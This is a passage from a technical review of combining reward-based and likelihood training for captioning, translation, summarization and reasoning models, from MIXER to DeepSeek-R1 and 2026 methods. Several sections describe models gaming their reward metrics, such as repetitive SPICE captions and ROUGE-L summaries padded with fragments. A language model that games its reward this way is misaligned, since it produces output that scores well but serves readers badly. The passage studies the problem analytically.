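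Here $c^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th sampled completion. If captions beginning "a red bus" average a score of 0.5, and a learned baseline predicted 0.8 after "a red", training makes "bus" less likely there, regardless of how the original sample continued. The completions don't need backpropagation, so this training takes only about twice as long as likelihood training. It also starts from a model already trained with likelihood.

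Liu and colleagues saw MIXER's mixture of losses as a way to compensate for its crude credit assignment. They found MIXER "very sensitive to the form of the annealing schedule", and to the learning rate and the baseline's settings. They reimplemented it with a reward that combined four word-matching scores in a weighted sum: BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Their first version reached a CIDEr of 92.4, below the 94.7 of plain likelihood training. With a different optimizer and careful tuning, it reached 99.1, compared with 101.3 for their own method.

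That took ten attempts, whereas repeated runs of their own method gave similar results. The ten attempts varied the learning rate and the baseline's gradient scaling, not the schedule. They are good evidence that MIXER was hard to tune, but they don't show that the schedule was the cause. It is also unclear whether the improvement came from valuing each word separately. Rennie and colleagues tried two variants of the same idea on MSCOCO and found no significant additional gain.

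### What the captions did with their freedom

Liu and colleagues set out to optimize SPICE, a newer metric that agreed better with human ratings than older metrics did. SPICE parses a caption into objects, attributes and relations and compares them with those in the human captions, but it barely measures grammar. Trained on SPICE alone, the model produced long, repetitive captions. For a picture of a fire engine, its caption described a red double-decker bus and included the words "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Training on BLEU-4 alone gave the best BLEU-4 of any system they tested, 34.6 compared with 29.4 for likelihood training, but lowered METEOR from 25.1 to 24.9.

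"Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr" argues that a metric that gives good captions high scores is adequate for ranking existing systems, but a training reward must give *only* good captions high scores, because the model will otherwise learn to produce bad captions that score well. It therefore adds SPICE and CIDEr together to form a reward called SPIDEr. Human raters judged captions for 492 images and rated 38% of the likelihood model's captions at least "okay". The model trained on SPIDEr did significantly better. It also beat the model trained on a combination of older metrics by four percentage points, despite scoring lower on all of those metrics. Raters gave 87% of human captions a passing grade, so the models still had a long way to go.

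Rennie and colleagues had similar trouble with CIDEr. At first, much of the improvement in the score came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a". They fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which lowers the reward for an unfinished caption. Training on METEOR instead raised the METEOR score from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5.

The warm start had solved the search problem for all these models. But once reward training began, only the reward could penalize bad English, and the models' language deteriorated where the reward missed errors. Both teams fixed the reward instead of adding back the likelihood loss. This was practical for captions because the reward already compared the output with five human captions per image. It is harder when the reward does not depend on human wording.

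### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried such a reward on a very large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers trained a pretrained language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage of likelihood training on worked solutions, because they suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model could discover. Such solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model used tags to separate its reasoning from its answer. The model attempted each question 16 times, and the average reward of those attempts served as the baseline, much as the average loss of the sampled set does in minimum risk training.

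The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Only the stages after pretraining relied on reinforcement learning alone, although people sometimes describe the whole model that way. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained by maximum likelihood to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. R1-Zero therefore began reinforcement learning after extensive pretraining, whereas REINFORCE had failed in 2015 when it started from a random model.

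Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution, the problem that a warm start does not solve. Nothing in the reward discouraged this. DeepSeek used a small KL penalty, but replaced the frozen reference model with the latest version every 400 steps in a run of 10,400. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift but did not tie the model to the language of its pretraining.

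In response, DeepSeek restored a supervised stage for the successor, DeepSeek-R1. Before starting reward training, the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of readable solutions. Many began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which the team filtered and had people and another model rewrite in a natural, conversational style. After fine-tuning, the model scored 71.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero, but its AIME accuracy was only 59.0%. Reward training then raised AIME accuracy to 74.0%. A second round of supervised training, on about 800,000 examples, followed by more reward training, raised it to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero.

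After the supervised stage, DeepSeek also added a reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. In an experiment without this reward, a smaller model trained on the same readable solutions gradually became less consistent as reinforcement learning continued. With the reward, its consistency stayed stable, but its coding performance fell slightly. Likelihood training before reinforcement learning was therefore not enough to preserve the language during it.

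### Warm starts in 2026

Most experiments on reasoning models since then have measured correct answers, so they provide more evidence about search than about readability. They suggest that the value of a separate supervised stage depends on what the pretrained model can already do. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports findings that this stage helps weak base models and can harm strong ones, and that reward-only training sometimes beats several combinations of supervised and reward-based training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls supervised training essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely produces an answer that earns a reward.

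*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of using supervised training to initialize a model for reward training. The model had to build a database and consult it while reasoning, in a format its pretraining had not prepared it for. Reward training straight from the base model failed, even with a suitable prompt and extra rewards for the format, and the model relied on memorized knowledge instead. Reward training worked when supervised training came first.

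Even a short supervised stage was enough. Models that began reward training from early checkpoints scored lower at first but ended up about level with the rest. More supervised training can do harm, possibly because likelihood training narrows the range of answers a model will try. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which checkpoints with higher accuracy after supervised training became weaker models after identical reward training. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) modified the supervised stage to keep the model's probabilities more spread out, and the score after reward training rose from 53.7% to 58.7%. Rennie's team had already cut short the likelihood training of their strongest captioner in 2016 to encourage exploration.

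The warm start can also be a checkpoint from partway through pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) starts from such checkpoints and compares reward training alone, supervised training alone, and one followed by the other, each run until it stops improving. *Primitives and Paths* summarizes research on these checkpoints and reports that reward training can improve reasoning substantially even when it starts relatively early in pretraining.

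*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for keeping the two stages separate. It compares supervised training followed by reward training with five methods that blend or alternate the two from the start. On a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, the two-stage method averaged 57.0 over six benchmarks, while the best mixed method averaged 53.2. Earlier papers had found the opposite, largely because of two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious bug discarded all but the first part of each batch's gradient during supervised training, which weakened the two-stage baseline but did not affect the mixed methods.

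The prefix-sampling result of Huang and colleagues is one of the comparisons the bugs affected. After the fixes, supervised training alone reaches 52.2, slightly above their method's 51.8.

The gap was much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model trained on little mathematics. The two-stage recipe averaged 43.7 on this model, and the best mixture averaged 21.5. After supervised training, the model received about 60% of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning. Two mixtures that Limozin and colleagues reran started near zero and never passed 30%, because they had few successes to learn from.

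The mixtures did better outside mathematics, where one averaged 62.5 on three benchmarks, against 59.9 for the two-stage recipe. All of them started from the base model, without a separate supervised stage. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture might still help after a proper warm start. The translation and summarization researchers of 2016 and 2017 used mixtures this way.

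## Keeping a weighted likelihood term in translation

In 2016, Google's translation researchers trained their model fully on likelihood, then on a mixture of reward and likelihood. They kept the likelihood term to stabilize training, so the model continued to learn from human translations throughout the reward phase. They didn't report results without the term, but two other groups compared training with and without it.

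### Google's mixed objective

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described an encoder-decoder with eight layers in each half. They trained it on 36 million sentence pairs for English–French and 5 million for English–German. One of their objections to likelihood was that the model never encounters incorrect translations in training, so nothing teaches it to prefer a slightly wrong one to a terrible one. After likelihood training had converged, they therefore switched to maximizing

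$$\alpha\,\log p_\theta(w\mid x)+\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y),\qquad \alpha=0.017$$

summed over the training sentences. The first term is the log-probability of the reference $w$, and the second is the expected reward. This second stage continued until BLEU stopped rising on a development set, a set of sentences held out for such decisions.

BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences, so the reward was a substitute called GLEU. It is based on the number of matching sequences of one to four words in the output and the reference. Precision is the number of matches divided by the total number of such sequences in the output, recall is the number of matches divided by the total in the reference, and GLEU is the smaller of the two. Using the smaller value penalizes both outputs that are too short, which have low recall, and padded outputs, which have low precision.

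The reference "police arrest three men after the robbery" contains 22 such sequences. The output "police arrest three men" contains ten, all of which match, so its precision is 1, its recall is 10/22 and its GLEU is 0.45. "Three men arrest police after the robbery" matches 11 of 22 and gets 0.50, so GLEU scores a headline that reverses the meaning higher than an incomplete one. The paraphrase about officers and a heist gets 0.05 because it shares only the word "the" with the reference. GLEU gives some credit for any overlap, which helps when every sentence needs its own reward, but it measures meaning no better than BLEU does.

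The baseline was the mean reward of 15 translations that the model sampled for the same source sentence. Both parts of the loss use the likelihood gradient described earlier. It is multiplied by $\alpha$ for the reference translation and by the reward minus the baseline for a sampled translation.

If the samples score 0.45 on average and one of them scores 0.50, its multiplier is 0.05. The reference's multiplier is always 0.017, so that sample has about three times as much weight in the reward part as the reference has in the likelihood part.

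When the first stage has converged, the likelihood gradients roughly cancel over the training data, so the likelihood term has little net effect at first. As the reward moves the model away from the human translations, they become less probable, and the likelihood term pulls the model back toward them more strongly.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, put this in a precise form. They start from the expected reward minus a penalty:

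$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(y)]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Here $p_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of the human translations used as demonstrations. The divergence is the average of $\log p_{\text{human}}-\log p_\theta$ over human text, and only the second logarithm depends on the model. The gradient of the penalty is therefore $\mu$ times the ordinary likelihood gradient. Google's objective is equivalent to maximizing GLEU with a penalty, weighted by 0.017, for diverging from human translators.

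The likelihood term keeps good translations probable but does little to prevent bad ones, because it averages over human translations. Suppose a model translates like a human 90% of the time and writes high-scoring nonsense the other 10%. Every human translation is now 0.9 times as probable as it was, so the divergence is $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$ and the weighted penalty is about 0.0018. The nonsense offsets this penalty if it scores just 0.018 more GLEU than a normal translation. The now common KL penalty against a frozen model usually averages over the trained model's own output instead. With the same weight, that penalty would be much larger, because the frozen model would give the nonsense almost no probability.

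### Higher BLEU and unchanged ratings

Likelihood training for English–French took about six days on 96 GPUs, and the mixed stage took another three. Averaged over eight models, test BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, test BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set.

Some of the French gain from reward training could also be obtained by improving the beam search. With plain beam search, the likelihood model scored 30.3 on the development set and the reward-trained model 32.0. Wu and colleagues then adjusted the search to stop it favouring short translations or leaving parts of the source untranslated. The best scores rose to 31.4 and 32.2, cutting the advantage of reward training from 1.7 points to 0.8. Their explanation is that reward training had already taught the model to cover the whole source sentence, since omissions and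 additions lower GLEU.

Combining the eight models into an ensemble raised the French scores to 40.35 before reward training and 41.16 after it. The German ensembles scored 26.20 and 26.30. People fluent in both languages rated the French ensembles' translations of 500 sentences from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). The average was 4.46 before reward training and 4.44 after it. The same raters gave human translations an average of 4.82 and an older phrase-based system 3.87, so they could at least tell very different systems apart.

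Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not measure what the raters valued. The second explanation fits the results of minimum risk training, where human evaluators did prefer the new translations after a much larger rise in BLEU. But the ratings give no evidence of an improvement. Google's researchers left reward training out of their experiments on the company's much larger production datasets because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

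*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) sets the likelihood term's weight $\alpha$ to 0.017 but reports no results for other values or for training without that term. Its only support for this choice is the statement that the mixture made training more stable.

### What likelihood added to actor-critic training

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained models both with and without a likelihood term. Their translator, the actor, learned from a second network, the critic. For every word in the vocabulary, the critic estimates the score that the sentence will earn from that point on if the actor chooses that word next. The critic reads the reference, which the actor can't do, but this causes no problem because only training requires the critic. The update covers all candidate words instead of just the sampled one:

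$$\nabla J\approx\sum_{t}\sum_{a}\hat Q_t(a)\,\nabla p_\theta(a\mid \hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_{t-1},x)$$

Here $\hat Q_t(a)$ is the critic's estimate for word $a$. This gradient is less noisy than REINFORCE but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. Both networks need pretraining, so Bahdanau and colleagues trained the actor by likelihood, then the critic on the frozen actor's output, and then both together.

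In preliminary experiments, the actor soon put nearly all its probability on one word at each step, and the gradient vanished. The reason lies in the softmax. The reward's push on the score of word $a$ is

$$p(a)\Big(\hat Q(a)-\sum_b p(b)\,\hat Q(b)\Big)$$

so a word with almost no probability gets almost no push, however good it is. Say the actor gives one word a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, and the critic values the second word 0.5 higher. The push on the second word is about 0.0005. If that word is also the reference word, the likelihood push on it is 0.999, or about 0.1 after multiplying by the weight of 0.1 that the team used in its first task. That is 200 times as strong, so likelihood can revive an option that the reward can no longer reach.

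The first task was spelling correction, in which the model restores text with 30% or 50% of its characters randomly replaced. Adding the likelihood gradient lowered the error rate in all four settings, for both actor-critic training and REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline. With half the characters replaced in ten-character strings, likelihood training alone left 38.12% of characters wrong, actor-critic training 35.89%, and the combination 34.60%. No training example appeared twice, so the improvement can't come from reduced overfitting to a small dataset.

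For translation, they used the German–English TED data from the MIXER experiments. With an encoder similar to MIXER's, plain REINFORCE after a warm start reached 20.92 BLEU without a curriculum. This was about the same as MIXER's 20.73, though it started from a likelihood model that was 1.6 points better. They then switched to a stronger recurrent encoder and compared training with and without the likelihood term.

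| Training after the warm start | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood model) | 25.82 | 27.56 |
| REINFORCE with critic | 27.42 | 27.75 |
| REINFORCE with critic, plus likelihood | 27.70 | 28.30 |
| Actor-critic | 27.27 | 27.75 |
| Actor-critic, plus likelihood | 27.49 | 28.53 |

With greedy search, most of the gain comes from the reward, and the likelihood term adds only 0.2 or 0.3 points. With beam search, actor-critic training alone scores 0.19 points higher than the likelihood model, and the mixture scores 0.97 higher. Switching from greedy to beam search adds 1.74 points to the likelihood model, 0.48 to the actor-critic model and 1.04 to the mixture. These differences would make sense if reward training concentrates the probabilities and likelihood spreads some of them out again, because beam search needs plausible alternatives to choose from.

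On a much larger English–French dataset of 12 million pairs, the actor-critic mixture raised beam-search BLEU from 30.71 to 31.13, while the REINFORCE mixture lowered it to 30.37. Bahdanau and colleagues reported no reward-only results on this dataset, so they showed the benefit of the likelihood term only on the small dataset and the spelling task. They also considered the term a partial fix and called for training methods whose gradients do not vanish when the model is nearly deterministic.

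### The weight sweep of 2018

By 2018, translation researchers had largely replaced recurrent networks with the Transformer, which relates the words of a sentence to one another through attention alone. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) tested whether the earlier methods still helped these stronger models. They weighted the likelihood by $\alpha$ and the reward by $1-\alpha$, and tried $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All the models had a warm start, and the BLEU scores are averages of at least five runs.

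| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Reward-only after a warm start | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Mixed, $\alpha=0.3$ | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

A weight of 0.3 on the likelihood term worked best. The mixed objective scored higher than reward-only training on all three language pairs, though only by 0.16 to 0.32 points. On English–German, adding the likelihood term improved the score as much as the reward had.

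The likelihood weight of 0.3 can't be compared directly with Google's 0.017 because the rewards had different scales. Lijun Wu and colleagues multiplied a smoothed BLEU score by the length of the reference. For a 25-word reference, a difference of 0.05 in BLEU becomes 1.25 in reward, or 0.875 after multiplying by 0.7. That is 2.9 times the likelihood weight, almost the same ratio as in the GLEU example. This comparison is rough because these models trained without a baseline.

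A learned baseline, which Ranzato and colleagues had considered important, made almost no difference. English–German BLEU was 27.25 with it and 27.23 without it. Lijun Wu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained translator concentrates its probability on a few similar translations, so a single sample represents them fairly well. This would also explain why reward training had so little left to improve.

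Additional training text raised BLEU more than the reward did. Adding text in one language, paired with machine translations, raised the Chinese–English likelihood model from 24.29 to 26.13. Training on the mixed objective then raised it to 26.73, so the reward still helped a much stronger model. However, Google's human ratings had given reason to doubt whether BLEU gains of this size make translations better.

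### Adjusting the balance during training

Researchers training reasoning models in 2025 and 2026 returned to the weighted sum, but many concluded that the weight should change during training. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHORD, whose loss is $(1-\mu)$ times the reward loss plus $\mu$ times the likelihood loss. The weight $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, then stays there. Fixed weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 all did worse than this schedule. The larger ones could do worse than training on the reward alone, and 0.02 did not significantly improve on reward-only training.

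The human text played a different role in the 2018 sweep, so this doesn't necessarily contradict it. The translation models had already trained on their references, so the likelihood term reinforced what they had learned. CHORD's model already answered mathematics problems in its own style, using about 660 tokens, while the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged more than 6,100. A constant likelihood weight kept pulling the model toward the demonstrations' style, which conflicted with the one it was developing through the reward.

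Even with the decaying weight, the model's solutions grew to about 6,100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which multiplies the likelihood loss on each word by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that word. The multiplier peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. Like the correction that Su and colleagues applied to prefixes, it limits the effect of very improbable words on the model. It also reduces the weight of words that already have a high probability, because reinforcing them made the model overconfident and stopped it from exploring.

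| Training | AMC (competition mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 52.1 | 45.8 |
| Best supervised stage, then reward | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| CHORD, decaying weight | 60.8 | 43.3 |
| CHORD, fixed weight of 0.1 with $p(1-p)$ | 62.5 | 56.2 |

With the per-word multiplier, a fixed overall weight was good enough, and solutions averaged about 2,400 tokens. The decaying schedule improved performance in mathematics but worsened it in general reasoning, so it apparently didn't prevent excessive copying from the demonstrations.

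Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, set the likelihood weight from the model's entropy $H$, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words:

$$w=0.5\,e^{-H}$$

If the model puts all its probability on one next word, $H$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If it splits the probability evenly between two words, the weight is 0.25. The weight was meant to limit the disruption from unfamiliar demonstrations while the model is uncertain, but it also strengthens the likelihood term when the model becomes deterministic, which is when that term was needed for Bahdanau's actor. Replacing this weight with a constant 1 lowered average accuracy from 59.1% to 55.1%. This is weak evidence for adapting the weight, because the adaptive weight never exceeds 0.5 and a smaller constant might have worked just as well.

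Lv and colleagues have the model attempt each problem several times, then choose one of the two losses based on the share of correct answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Qwen models train on the demonstration only if every attempt fails, while Llama models also do so if no more than a quarter of the attempts succeed. Llama, the weaker model, therefore gets more supervision. For both models, supervision on a problem stops once they solve it often enough. *GAC* (2026) uses three running averages to adapt the mixture to noise in training, which adds less than 1% to the running time. The reward loss fluctuated less with this method than with three other mixing rules.

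Better baselines have since reduced the apparent benefit of some of these methods. Limozin and colleagues found that the supervised model in the *SRFT* comparison had been trained with a learning rate ten times lower than in comparable work. With better settings, that baseline scored 5.5 points higher, which cut *SRFT*'s lead from 7.6 points to 2.1. The switching method averaged 52.7 on their six mathematics benchmarks, barely above supervised training alone and well below the two-stage recipe. They didn't rerun CHORD, but they list it among the methods whose supervised baselines may need checking.

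*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tests a simpler combination with no adaptive weight. At each step, training computes a supervised update and a reward update separately from the same copy of the model, then averages the results. Among methods with one demonstration per problem, this one was the most likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts at every pretraining checkpoint tested, and it beat the two-stage recipe on that measure.

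## Keeping a weighted likelihood term in summarization

Google's researchers had kept a likelihood term to stabilize training. A year later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) at Salesforce used nearly the same loss for a different reason. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, they argued that a model can raise its ROUGE score without writing a better summary. They thought a language model, which predicts each word from the words before it, measures readability better than ROUGE does. Likelihood training fits such a model, so they expected the reward to raise ROUGE while the likelihood term kept the summaries readable. They also asked people to rate summaries from models trained with and without the term, which Google had not done.

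### A likelihood weight of 0.0016

The task was to summarize whole news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs about 287,000 training articles with summaries of several sentences. After truncation, the articles averaged 632 tokens and the summaries 53, whereas MIXER's headlines had at most 15 words. Encoder-decoder models often produced repetitive text in summaries of this length.

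In the Salesforce model, an LSTM encoder reads the article in both directions and an LSTM decoder writes the summary, copying names and rare words directly from the article. Two attention mechanisms are meant to prevent repetition. One lowers the weight of article words that have already received much attention, and the other lets the decoder look back at what it has written. Another rule, applied only after training, gives zero probability during beam search to any word that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary. The rule is used because human summaries almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice.

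Paulus and colleagues first trained the model by likelihood, with scheduled sampling for a quarter of the words. Starting from the best likelihood model, they then compared training on the reward alone with training on a mixed objective:

$$L=\gamma\,L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{ML}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the self-critical loss from image captioning. Its baseline is the score of the model's greedy output. The reward was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE explained below.

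The likelihood loss has a weight of only 0.0016, about a tenth of Google's, but the reward loss is also small. Its gradient is multiplied by the difference between the ROUGE scores of the sampled and greedy summaries, which may be only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sample beats the greedy summary by 0.02, the reward part has $0.9984\times0.02/0.0016\approx12$ times the weight of the likelihood part, and if the difference is 0.002, about 1.25 times. If the scores tie, the reward gradient is zero and only the human-written summary changes the model.

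The likelihood part can have even more influence than these ratios suggest. Much of the reward gradient cancels because samples score both above and below the baseline, while the likelihood gradient always pushes towards the reference. Updates are also larger for words the model considered unlikely. Suppose the model gave a sampled word a probability of 0.9 and the reference word a probability of 0.1. Before weighting, the gradient has a size of 0.1 on the sampled word's score and 0.9 on the reference word's score. After weighting, the reward part's gradient is about 1.4 times as large as the likelihood part's, rather than twelve times.

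### The highest score and the lowest readability

ROUGE-1 works like ROUGE-2 but counts single words. Paulus and colleagues reported F-scores, which combine precision and recall, so unnecessary words lowered the score, unlike in the MIXER experiments.

The ratings covered 100 randomly chosen test articles. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, read each article alongside the reference summary and the models' summaries, without knowing which was which. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

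| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward-only after a warm start | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The paper's abstract reports a record ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 on this dataset and that people judged the model's summaries to be of higher quality, but these results come from different models. The reward-only model set the record, but people found its summaries the least readable. They rated the mixed model highest, although it scored 1.29 points lower. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 39.2.

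Signs of the problem were already visible in the automatic scores. Compared with likelihood training, reward-only training raised ROUGE-L by 3.59 points but ROUGE-2 by only 0.94. The mixed objective raised ROUGE-L by 1.41 and ROUGE-2 by 1.01. The reward-only model therefore matched more of the reference's words than the mixed model did, but no more of its word pairs.

On a second dataset, about 589,000 *New York Times* articles with abstracts averaging 40 tokens, the mixture scored only slightly below reward-only training. ROUGE-1 was 44.26 for likelihood training, 47.22 for reward-only training and 47.03 for the mixture. Paulus and colleagues reported no human ratings for these summaries, so it is unclear whether the reward-only summaries were also badly written.

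### How ROUGE-L rewards fragments

One test article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a technical failure. The reward-only model's summary had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 50.00, compared with 44.00 for the mixed model and 41.58 for the likelihood model. It begins with a good sentence about Button missing his 100th race for McLaren, but later reads "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." Its last two sentences are "In" and "And", surrounded by stray full stops. Paulus and colleagues found that short, truncated sentences near the end were the reward-only model's most common readability problem.

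ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, give the formula for summaries of several sentences. It compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the output and pools the words that match. If $M$ words match, the output has $n$ words and the reference has $m$, then precision is $M/n$, recall is $M/m$, and the F-score with equal weights is

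$$F=\frac{2M}{n+m}$$

Suppose the reference is "police arrest three men after the robbery". The output "After the robbery. Three men. Police arrest." gets a perfect score because each fragment matches part of the reference and the formula doesn't depend on the order of the fragments.

The Button summary benefits in the same way. In one reference sentence, Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Rosberg at every race of the season. The three fragments quoted above match ten of the sentence's 17 words, and the one-word sentence "And" matches another, although one of the fragments credits Button with Hamilton's qualifying.

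Paulus and colleagues don't specify whether their reward pooled matches this way, but any F-score can reward padding. If the model adds $k$ words and $h$ of them match, the score rises whenever

$$\frac{h}{k}>\frac{F}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a fragment to a summary raises the score if more than about a fifth of the fragment's words match words in the reference that were still unmatched. Common words such as "in" and "the" have a good chance of matching, and the score doesn't depend on whether the added words form a sentence.

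When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly. The padding rule may explain this if the reward was an F-score. ROUGE-2 scores on this dataset are around 0.16, so extra text raises the score if just over about 8% of its word pairs match.

### What the ratings can support

Paulus and colleagues reported no significance test, but a later experiment suggests how noisy their ratings may have been. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, also had five people rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, and their 95% confidence intervals were between ±0.16 and ±0.19. If the 2017 ratings were about as noisy, the difference between two models had a margin of error of roughly 0.24. The reward-only model's readability was 2.58 points below the likelihood model's,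 far too much to be chance. The mixture's leads over the likelihood model were only 0.28 for readability and 0.31 for relevance, barely more than the margin. The ratings are therefore strong evidence that the mixture avoided the damage done by reward-only training, but much weaker evidence that it improved on plain likelihood training.

It is also unclear why the mixture avoided the damage. Its ROUGE-1 gain was a little over half that of reward-only training, so the likelihood term may only have slowed how quickly the model learned to produce high-scoring fragments. A reward-only model stopped early, at a ROUGE-1 of 39.87, might have been just as readable. Paulus and colleagues didn't report that comparison, or results for any mixture other than $\gamma=0.9984$.

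The ban on repeated three-word sequences makes the ratings harder to interpret. It applied to all three models, so the raters never saw how much each would have repeated itself, and repetition was the problem the paper addressed. The ban may also have affected the models unequally. It forces a decoder that is about to repeat a phrase to choose a less probable word, which may have caused some of the fragments in the reward-only model's summaries.

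The ratings also did not measure accuracy separately. The mixed model's summary of the Button article includes the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is easy to read but false. In the article, the 11 races were those since a collision between Hamilton and Rosberg, who were the actual teammates.

### A mixed loss that failed

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the 2017 ratings in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* and found that ROUGE-L's rank correlation with them was weak, at 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance. A correlation of 1 would mean that ROUGE-L ranked the summaries in the same order as the raters, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

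Scialom and colleagues then trained a different summarizer on the ROUGE-L reward. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62, but when three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles, readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries often started sensibly and then became meaningless. The researchers state that all their reward-trained models used the mixed loss, but they don't give the value of $\gamma$ for this run, so the likelihood weight may have been very small. Still, this is the strongest evidence against relying on the mixture, because the likelihood term did not keep the summaries readable.

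Scialom and colleagues blamed the reward and designed a better one. They made questions by hiding names in the article, then checked whether a question-answering model could find the answers in the summary, which had to be clear enough for the model to understand. They combined the question-answering scores with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to some of the 2017 ratings. With this reward, readability was 6.96, not significantly different from the 7.07 of likelihood training, and relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21. When they weighted the three parts of the reward equally, which gave ROUGE-L more weight, readability fell to 5.94.

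They used $\gamma=0.5$ for these models because it worked better than 0.9984, and concluded that with a better reward, the model doesn't need the likelihood term to produce readable summaries. But in their formula, as in the original, $\gamma$ multiplies the reward term, so lowering it to 0.5 makes the likelihood term about 600 times stronger relative to the reward term. The improvement may come from the new reward, the stronger likelihood term, or both.

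### Summarizers that reused the loss

Several teams adopted the mixed loss in 2018, usually to keep the summaries readable, but chose very different weights. Pasunuru and Bansal set $\gamma$ between 0.9985 and 0.9999, depending on the reward. Celikyilmaz, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization*, tried 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and found 0.97 best for almost all their models. The likelihood weight ranged from 0.0001 to 0.03, a factor of 300, although different rewards and baselines make these numbers hard to compare. None of these teams published ratings for a reward-only version, so the 2017 study remained the main evidence for keeping the likelihood term.

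Pasunuru and Bansal mostly worked on the reward. They used two rewards, a version of ROUGE that gave important words more weight and a measure of entailment, which is whether each sentence of the summary follows logically from the reference. They multiplied the entailment reward by the length of the output relative to the reference, because very short sentences can get misleadingly high entailment scores. To avoid balancing the two rewards, they alternated between them from one batch of training examples to the next. ROUGE-1 rose from 39.41 for their likelihood model to 40.43. In a blind comparison on 100 articles, people found the new summaries more readable in 54 cases and those of an earlier model in 33. The earlier model came from another team, so this comparison doesn't show what the mixed loss contributed.

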